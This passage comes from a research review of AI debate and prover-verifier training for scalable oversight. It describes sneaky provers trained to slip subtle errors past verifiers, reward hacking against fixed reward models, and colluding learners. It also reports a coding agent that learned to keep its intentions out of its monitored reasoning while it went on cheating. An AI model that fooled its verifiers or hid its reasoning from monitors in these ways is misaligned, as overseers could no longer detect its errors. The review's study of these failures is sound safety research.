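| Both commit at once, then the question arrives | A reliable protocol is stable, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The verifier commits before it sees the question, and the prover responds | Every equilibrium is a reliable protocol |
| The verifier sees the question before it commits | The verifier can fix on the right answer and ignore the prover |

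A prover that commits first has a reason to be vague. Suppose half the questions have the answer yes. If the prover sends clear evidence whenever it has some, the verifier can learn to tell the two cases apart, giving "yes" a probability of, say, 0.95 in the true cases and 0.05 in the false ones. The prover's average loss is then (−ln 0.95 − ln 0.05)/2 = 1.52. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than giving "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss drops to 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of producing so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

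A verifier that moves first can commit to a rule such as "yes only if there is a blue plus at the position you send". The prover cannot change the rule, so its best response is to send the position of a blue plus whenever there is one. For the same reason, the judge in the previous section's invented example did best to ignore a verbal trick once it anticipated the debater's response.

Making the verifier commit first takes a lot of computation in training, so Anil and colleagues alternated ordinary gradient updates between the two networks. On their simplest task, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update. Hammond and Adam-Day's theory instead favours a verifier that changes slowly, so theory alone doesn't determine the best ratio of updates.

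### Verifiers that have met only cooperative provers

A verifier can be very accurate in training without checking anything. If the prover is always trained to help the verifier answer correctly, the two can develop a private code, with one message for yes and another for no, and the verifier only has to read the code. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze each trained verifier and attacked it. In one attack they kept training the prover to get a "yes". In the other they used an optimiser instead of the prover to search for the most convincing message.

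Verifiers from the game accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones under both attacks. Verifiers that had trained with cooperative provers also accepted every true claim, but they rejected none of the false ones. (The paper's tables label this column precision, but on evenly split questions a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 50%. A figure of zero fits specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is the term in the tables' captions.)

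The debaters that conceded in Khan and colleagues' early debates were cooperative provers in this sense, so a judge trained on their debates could be just as easy to deceive.

### Rounds of practice with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, moved the game to language models and grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family for both roles. In the run they describe most fully, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, measured in training compute. They trained the two models on separate halves of the problems.

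Each round has two phases. The verifier trains first, on solutions whose final answers the researchers can check. Half the solutions for each problem are correct and half are wrong, and the verifier learns to score the correct ones higher. The starting prover writes all the solutions in the first round. In later rounds, provers from every earlier round contribute a share.

The prover then trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. It is a single model whose prompt assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role at random. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average score of the other attempts in the same role, as in this example:

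| Solution (invented scores) | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above the average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above the average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, below the average | −1 | −1 |

An unconvincing solution receives a penalty of 1 even when it fits the role, so the prover learns to be convincing first and to fit its role second. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, with a fixed penalty for any solution that did not fit the role. Progress became erratic, and in some later rounds the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed than before.

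They suspect that under this reward the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. This shortcut would work because the helpful prover is usually right and the sneaky one usually wrong. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the main reward, it guessed almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to chance throughout the last one. With the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart. Joint training in debate carries the same risk if the debater writes differently when it defends a wrong answer.

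The sneaky prover's tricks became much smaller over the rounds. One high-scoring early solution, to a problem about a boy who has sold 60% of his 120 glasses of lemonade, discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculates about pressure from his relatives. A typical trick by round 3 appears in a problem where two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and a $50 gallon covers 400. The solution is neatly set out but states that 1,150/400 is 3.25, when it is 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

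### How much harder the later verifiers were to fool

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more steps to write wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been because one model played both roles, and training the helpful role held the sneaky one back. The researchers therefore trained fresh provers, with only the sneaky role, against the verifier from each round. They used the main reward, the alternative reward, and one based only on the verifier's score. Attacks using the first two rewards counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and these scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. Attacks using the third counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

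All three attacks took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After round 0, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

This is good evidence that practice helped. Each round restarts the verifier from the same initial model and gives it the same amount of training, so the later verifiers differ only in the solutions they learned from. The attackers played no part in producing those solutions, but they started from the same model as the provers that did. They were also limited to 8,000 training steps, and longer training might have produced stronger attacks. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show a verifier to be robust against every sneaky prover.

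Larger verifiers were harder to fool, but only up to a point. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable, and one solution to a question about a father's age gave the answer in dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes, but they tuned the training mix for only one verifier size, which could also have affected the result. In Anthropic's joint training experiment, the judge and the debaters all started from Claude 2. If Kirchner and colleagues are right, this put the judge at a disadvantage, though hiding the story from the judge may have changed that.

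A stronger verifier isn't enough by itself either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two fixed verifiers that checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The model trained against the weaker verifier got worse after step 200, while the one trained against the stronger verifier improved throughout training. The stronger verifier still gave credit that the panel did not.

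A verifier can seem hard to fool when it is tested only against models that have not practised fooling it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions before the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, over at most 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Neither model was trained for the task, and the rates cover only two prompted strategies, so they are weak evidence of how often a prover trained to fool its verifier would succeed.

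### Could people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted solutions that people can check. They had found that when a prover was trained only to be correct, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable, even though the answers were right. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's solutions.

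In the main test of the game, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with up to 45 seconds per solution. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. The same features thus seem to have made solutions easier to check for both the contractors and the verifier, even though the verifier is a small language model.

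The results for sneaky solutions are weaker and come from a pilot. Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, with a minute for each solution. They were fairly good at spotting wrong solutions, but got worse in later rounds. Tiredness could explain some of the decline, though practice should have pushed accuracy up. If the decline is real, the training that made the verifier harder to fool also made the prover better at fooling people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such a prover to train models to find errors.

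### Separating solving from explaining

The helpful prover was less accurate than a prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the helpful prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. They proposed using one model to get the answer right and another to make the solution legible.

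A solver trains only to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can follow it, but must keep the same answer. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer. It is shown the correct answer so that it can avoid it without solving the problem. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from both translators. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer, so the training penalises it for being very convincing.

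Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their own version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first.

The gap is probably exaggerated. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in their ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its low score. They ran only two rounds and did not test the solutions on people. The division of labour could still be useful in debate, because any bluffing a separate critic learned would stay out of the model that answers questions.

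### Updating the reward model in ordinary reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model has no sneaky role, but the trained model can still find wrong answers that score well. *Cooper* used a sample of 10,000 mathematics problems to compare a fixed reward model with one that kept learning during the run.

With the fixed reward model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved at first, but at around step 120 its accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52% while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. A Llama model showed the same pattern.

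| Accuracy on the MATH500 test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Updated reward model | 58.05% | 34.88% |
| Rule-based checker only | 57.55% | 34.20% |

The updates prevented the collapse but had little other benefit. A simple program that compares the final answer with a reference answer worked almost as well when used as the reward.

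The labels for the updates also came from that program. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions (63%) because it cannot read answers in unusual formats. After each batch of problems, the training procedure picks a response that the program accepted as the good example. An assistant model then rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if the program does not reject the result. The reward model learns to score the original response above the rewritten one.

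The program's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected in that test were correct. This probably matters little here, because the assistant had instructions to make the answer wrong. More importantly, unlike a debate judge, the reward model has the reference answer each time it scores a response. It has to recognise whether two answers match, which is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound.

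Other studies support regular updates but suggest that their benefits are limited. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated training in which researchers kept refitting the reward model to a trusted one. Exploitation shrank with each repetition, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some exploitation always remained. Restarting the policy (the model being trained) from its original version each time was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Kirchner and colleagues also restarted their prover each round.

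The two learners can also learn to collude. In *V1* (2026), one model learns to solve problems and to verify its own solutions, with known answers as labels. If all its solutions are obviously wrong, it can earn a high verification reward just by rejecting them. *V1* prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs of solutions in which at least one is correct. Debaters and a judge with separate parameters have less incentive to collude, but developers might well build all of them from one model to save computing power.

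### Does the judge only push debaters towards subtler tricks?

When a judge learns to spot one trick, the debaters may switch to another that it cannot detect. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to all training in which the evaluator keeps changing. They argue that repairing an evaluator changes what the policy adapts to, and that the two can end up with the same blind spots. In one experiment they describe, a second model monitored a coding agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. Once the monitor's verdicts affected the agent's training, the agent learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

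The sneaky solutions about lemonade and paint fit this pattern. Whether subtler errors cancel the benefit of a better judge depends on who else checks the answers. Suppose a judge accepts 30 of 100 wrong answers and a human reviewer catches 20 of those, leaving 10. After practice, the judge accepts 12, but these are so subtle that the reviewer catches only 2, so 10 still get through. Without a reviewer, practice would have cut the errors from 30 to 12.

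Wang, Tian and colleagues recommend two safeguards. The evaluator should train directly against the policy's current exploits rather than just follow its behaviour, and its labels should come from outside the loop. Models that generate their own reward signals often fail to build a reliable evaluator. Kirchner's verifiers and *Cooper* meet both conditions to some degree, because a subtle error still produces a wrong final answer, which a program can detect even when nobody noticed the trick.

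Experiments with reward models also suggest that practice reduces a judge's weaknesses rather than just replacing them with new ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to find responses that fool leading reward models, then added them to the training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit, and the models trained with them performed better. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), models trained with hardened reward models drifted less from their starting behaviour, and a model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training brought no significant further gain. The model judge might itself have missed subtle exploits.

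Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that both attacks and defences can carry over from one area to another. They trained a "hacker" model to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model, and an "auditor" to detect the hacks from the reward model's internal activations. A hacker that had practised cheating on code also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. An auditor trained in one area helped to suppress exploits in others. If defences carry over as easily as attacks, a judge would not need to practise against every trick.

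### What an opponent changes

None of these verifiers sees an opponent's argument. Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to consultancy, because the verifier reads one solution at a time and has to find any flaw alone. In a debate about the paint problem, the opponent could point to the division and ask the judge to check it. Subtle errors would then matter less, if the opponent finds them and the judge believes the opponent.

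Practice against sneaky provers, which can only make wrong answers look right, does not prepare a judge for a dishonest opponent that makes a right answer look wrong. The critics that trained against a fixed judge sometimes did this by inventing quotations and making harsh but empty attacks. A judge would also need practice against false accusations, so its training data would need to include many correct answers under attack.

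The rewards also differ. A helpful prover earns its full reward only for a correct solution, so the known answers train the prover as well as the verifier. In a debate with assigned sides, the judge's verdict alone determines both debaters' rewards, and the debater with the wrong answer may have the advantage if the judge has a weakness. Training therefore depends more on the debate judge than it did on Kirchner's verifier.

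The attack with fresh provers would be easy to repeat in debate, but no published experiment appears to have tried it. Radhakrishnan saved his judge at steps 0, 25 and 50. Someone could freeze judges like these, train new debaters from scratch against each one, and count the steps until the debaters win as often with wrong answers as with right ones. If the new debaters needed no more steps to do this against the last judge than against the first, most of the last judge's extra accuracy would come from familiarity with the debater it trained with.

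## Can a judge trained on known answers be trusted where answers are unknown?

The researchers described so far trained their judges on questions with known answers. Developers want to use debate on questions that nobody has answered, such as whether a long piece of AI-written research contains an error, so they would have to train a judge on one kind of question and use it on another.

A judge trained on questions with known answers can become less accurate on questions without them, because the new questions may be harder or may call for a different kind of judgement. Nobody would see the drop, since the verdicts can't be scored without an answer key.

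### A judge that labels new questions

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried a small version of this in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a judge on questions with known answers, had it label a second set of questions, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The design comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weak model stands in for a human supervisor and a stronger model learns from its imperfect labels. The stronger model can outperform its teacher if it already knows a lot about the task and the labels only have to bring out that knowledge.

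The researchers turned each item in four datasets into a question with a proposed answer, which is either correct or incorrect. Two copies of Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, argued opposite sides for three turns. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen-7B on half of the items, with the debate added to each item and the gold label as the target. They trained four such judges, each on differently sampled debates. They averaged the four judges' probabilities to label each item in the other half, then trained Qwen-14B on these labels.

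The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels they had closed:

gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on true labels − weak model).

On SciQ, a set of science questions, this is (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0), or 76%. With labels from a weak model that had read no debates, it is 44%.

| Test accuracy | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
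|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no debates | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Strong model, labels from that weak model | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Strong model, labels from one debate judge | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Strong model, labels from four debate judges | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Strong model, true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The fractions of the gap recovered look large because the gaps are small. Debate added between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points to the strong model's accuracy. On AnthropicHH, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method recovered 70% of the gap, but every model scored at about chance, so the figure means very little.

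A single debate judge improved the strong model by at most 0.2 points, and most of the gain came from using four judges. Averaging alone doesn't seem to explain this, because four judges that read the same debates did at most 0.2 points better than one. Different debates about the same item apparently gave the judges different information. Lang and colleagues did not report results for a group of four weak models trained without debates, which would have settled whether averaging explains the gain. They also did not report how accurate the judges' labels were, so the judges' improvement can only be inferred from the performance of the strong model trained on their labels.

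Their sample debate suggests why one transcript adds so little. The question is what people use to lift scrap iron and rolls of steel, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The opposing debater claims that electromagnets hold and manipulate these materials but cannot lift them. The other side denies this and repeats that electromagnets lift magnetic materials. The researchers call this reply convincing, but it contains no evidence, and a judge could decide between the two only by already knowing the answer. Debates of more than three turns made the strong model less accurate, which the researchers attribute to Qwen-14B's trouble with long transcripts.

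The experiment shows that a judge trained on gold labels can produce useful labels for questions it has no answer key for. But the labelled and unlabelled halves came from the same dataset, so the judge ruled on the same kind of question it had trained on. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), an earlier attempt in which a weak model labelled SciQ answers after reading two debaters' explanations, also stayed within one dataset.

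### How much the task matters

Before anyone had trained judges on several tasks, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the benefit of debate varies between tasks when judges are prompted but not trained. Three of its nine tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the QuALITY debates. Five were closed questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The last used college-level questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

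When the article was hidden from the judges, all of them except Gemma 7B were more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. All four did best when the researchers gave them the article. On the closed questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate than answering alone. On the image questions, debate and answering alone did not differ significantly. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in all three groups of questions.

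A judge trained on one group of tasks would therefore bring habits to the other group that may not suit it. When the article is hidden, the judge depends on the debaters for facts and does well to follow whoever has the better verified quotation. On a closed question there may be nothing to quote, and following the more fluent debater helps only when that debater knows more than the judge. The same study found that judge accuracy rose with debater skill on the hidden-article tasks but hardly changed on the closed ones.

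It also found that asking the judges to reason before their verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy, which casts doubt on training judges to do this in every case. The researchers suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning displaces better reasoning by the debaters. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, however, the judges that gained from debate were those that checked solutions for themselves. Both findings can be true because checking helps only a judge that is able to do it, so the right habit depends on the judge as well as the task.

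In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics to their programming and logic tasks, which lets readers compare the same untrained judge on two subjects. The table shows how the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions) changes when it hears a critic as well as the solver.

| Critic and judge | Programming | Mathematics |
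|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.3 points | +6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.1 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |

The gpt-oss judge seems to benefit from debate on mathematics but not on programming. The mathematics gain arises partly because, in the comparison condition, the solver gave several speeches in its own defence that misled the judge. When the judge read only the mathematics solution, its macro-F1 was 0.750, about the same as the 0.746 it reached after a full debate. For the strongest Qwen pair, debate beat the solution alone by 0.05 on mathematics and 0.17 on programming.

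Elasky and colleagues also suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges simply agreeing with a critic that is usually right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge reached the right verdict in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that difference arises because the questions the critic gets wrong are harder. Still, a judge that mostly agrees with the critic will look well trained on any task where the critic is honest and capable, and will fail when the critic has learned to win the judge's agreement even when it is wrong.

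These judges were all prompted, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) thought fine-tuning might change the results, because models are trained to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. A small, informal experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions without hidden text, supports this idea. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on debates between copies of GPT-4o, were about 6 points more accurate than blind judges trained on the same questions. An untrained GPT-3.5 that read the debates did not beat the trained blind judge. Training can apparently make debate useful on closed questions, but these judges, like Lang's, were tested on the same kind of question they had trained on.

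### Freezing the judge and changing the task

Radhakrishnan proposed a direct test in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Debaters learn to argue on several tasks with known answers while the judge learns from the correct answers, as in his own experiment. The researchers check that the judge has improved on new questions from the same tasks, then freeze it and move to a task it has never seen. Debaters train on the new task by self-play, with the frozen judge's verdicts as their only reward, and preferably they share no parameters with the earlier debaters. The researchers use the new task's answer key only to score the verdicts. If the approach works, the judge should become reliable on the new task once the new debaters have learned to argue well.

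The test copies the situation developers would face, where they can train the debaters on the new questions but cannot correct the judge. The judge's accuracy on those questions needs to be compared with other results.

| Judge's accuracy on the new task (invented) | New debaters untrained | New debaters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no debate training | 66% | 64% |
| Judge trained on other tasks, then frozen | 70% | 75% |
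| Judge trained on the new task itself | 78% | 80% |

The frozen judge starts 4 points above the untrained one and ends 11 points above it, because stronger debaters give the frozen judge better evidence but lower the untrained judge's accuracy. By Lang's formula, the frozen judge recovers (75 − 64) / (80 − 64), or 69%, of what training on the new task would have gained. If its accuracy had fallen from 70% to 62%, the debaters would have found weaknesses that the earlier tasks had not exposed. A test that stopped before the debaters trained would miss those weaknesses.

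No published experiment appears to have frozen a trained judge and then trained new debaters against it on a new task. Arnesen and colleagues did this, but on the same QuALITY task the judge was trained on. Radhakrishnan called the shortage of suitable tasks the biggest bottleneck, and it may still be one. Elasky and colleagues rejected three datasets because too many of the answer labels were wrong, and four others because their own models already scored as high as the labels allowed. A test of transfer needs several tasks that have neither problem and differ enough from one another to count as new.

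Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure if the debaters choose which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge that believes whatever the model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything. They propose to measure how much more the judge rewards a model for arguing for the truth:

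agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability it assigns to the false answer when the model argues for that one. A judge that assigns 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.29, and the credulous judge scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. When two copies of a model argue opposite sides at the same time, as in Radhakrishnan's design, the measure is equivalent to the judge's own score. The measure matters more in set-ups like the mathematics experiments with a solver and a critic.

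Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that oversight methods may do well in such experiments only because the topics have known answers. This limits the freeze-and-transfer test too. A task has an answer key because somebody could work out or check its answers, so every task in the test is among the more checkable ones. Success on an unseen task with a key would be some evidence that the judge would succeed on tasks without one, especially if the test tasks differed widely, but it would not prove it.

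### Who should supply the labels?

One response is to ask the judge only for rulings that people can check. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, the debaters narrow their disagreement until it depends on one small claim, as the holiday debate depended on how long it takes to get a passport. People could judge such a claim reliably even when they could not judge the whole question. The team whose Qwen critic learned to reject every solution suggests fine-tuning the judge on these human verdicts until it judges final claims at least as well as people do. The judge would then rule only on the kind of claim for which it has labels. The team would be confident in debate only for tasks where people can settle the final claims.

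This moves the difficulty to the debaters, who have to find a small claim that decides the question. Guan and Hou's prover often broke claims into parts that had little to do with the original. The debaters also choose which claim reaches the judge. Suppose the judge is right about 98% of small claims and its errors are independent. It would then be wrong about a randomly chosen claim 2% of the time. But if an argument contains 50 claims that a dishonest debater could dispute, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A debater that knows the judge's weaknesses will steer the debate towards that claim. Its opponent may be able to steer it back, but whether it usually can is an empirical question.

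The plan from Anthropic and New York University, which Radhakrishnan's experiment followed, deliberately has the judge read the whole debate and does not require it to rest its verdict on a single point. The researchers expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions very resource-intensive to resolve and perhaps others impossible. Training such a judge requires labels for whole debates, which exist only where the final answer is known. The choice between judging a single point and judging the whole debate therefore determines how much a developer has to rely on transfer to questions with unknown answers.

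Another option is to use the strongest available model as the judge and rely on its general ability. The Qwen team thinks AI companies may want this, because their newest models seem no less aligned than older ones. The team also considers it compatible with human labels, since a company could fine-tune its best model on people's verdicts about small claims and hope that good judgement extends further. Kenton and colleagues expect the opposite, so they used the weaker model as the judge in their 2026 experiments.

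In the 2024 study, stronger models were generally better judges. But a judge as strong as the debaters has less to gain from them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate on closed questions after hearing a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that the solver's rebuttal helped a weakened judge but made no difference to the standard one in preliminary runs. A developer who uses the strongest model as the judge therefore mostly gives up the extra accuracy that debate provides. The critic may still be useful in training, where it kept the solver from impersonating the judge, but nobody has tested this with a judge as able as the debaters.

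A judge from the same model family as the debaters may also share their blind spots. All of Elasky's pairs came from one family, and the team acknowledges that the critic's and judge's errors may therefore be correlated. The Gemini judges in the 2024 study rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers thought the judges might prefer writing from their own family. Carro and colleagues mention a jury of different judges as a possible defence against systematic errors, but fine-tuning every judge on the same labels would probably make the jury less diverse.

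### How reliable must the verdicts be?

Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner set out what debaters can learn from verdicts alone in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, one debater proposes an answer, both sides exchange arguments, and the debaters then receive the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The judge may rule wrongly when the honest side argues badly. The theory requires only that the true answer can always be defended. For a debate with one argument per side, this means that for every question x there is exactly one answer y, the true one, for which

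some argument p exists such that v(x, p, r) = y for every reply r,

where v is the judge's verdict.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the honest side can always win by arguing well. A judge that is right in 75% of debates can meet this requirement if all its mistakes follow from poor arguments by the honest side, while one that is right in 95% fails if, on a few questions, the wrong side has a trick that no reply can defeat. Training new debaters against a frozen judge is a better test than measuring accuracy on labelled debates, because it gives the honest side time to find the winning argument and the dishonest side time to find the trick.

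The researchers also allow a limited number of verdicts to be wrong for no reason the debaters could learn. In one example, if every verdict fits a judge that meets the requirement, debaters that cooperate to find the truth make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. If an average of 100 verdicts are arbitrarily wrong, the debaters can expect at least 150 wrong answers, whatever strategy they use.

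More generally, let d be the number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes when the verdicts are reliable, and k the number of wrong verdicts. For every d, there are cases where the mistakes grow in proportion to k × d. The researchers give a method that keeps them below 16kd on average. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the labels themselves and makes roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term, so its error rate approaches the share of wrong labels. With debate, the error rate can stay several times higher than the share of wrong verdicts.

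The debaters must work out which of many possible judges they face. A single wrong verdict can contradict the correct candidate, so they cannot safely rule out any candidate until more than k verdicts have contradicted it. They also cannot tell from a win whether the answer was true.

These worst-case results use artificial examples, with questions and errors chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, so they do not predict how often a trained language model would go wrong. On an unfamiliar task, a judge might still do worse than these results suggest, because they assume a limited number of wrong verdicts. A judge that misunderstands the task could make the same mistake on every question of a certain type.

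The reliability of verdicts would also matter to anyone defending the use of a model trained this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the idea to debate. On Lechner and colleagues' analysis, a high score for the judge on labelled questions would not be enough evidence for a safety case. The developer would also need reasons to believe that an honest debater can win on the questions the model will face in use, and an estimate of how many wrong verdicts would be acceptable in that use.

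*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for AI alignment because researchers tend to write them after development as justifications, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For a debate judge, the industry approach would mean repeating the tests with newly trained debaters whenever the debating model changes or the developer gives the judge a new kind of question.
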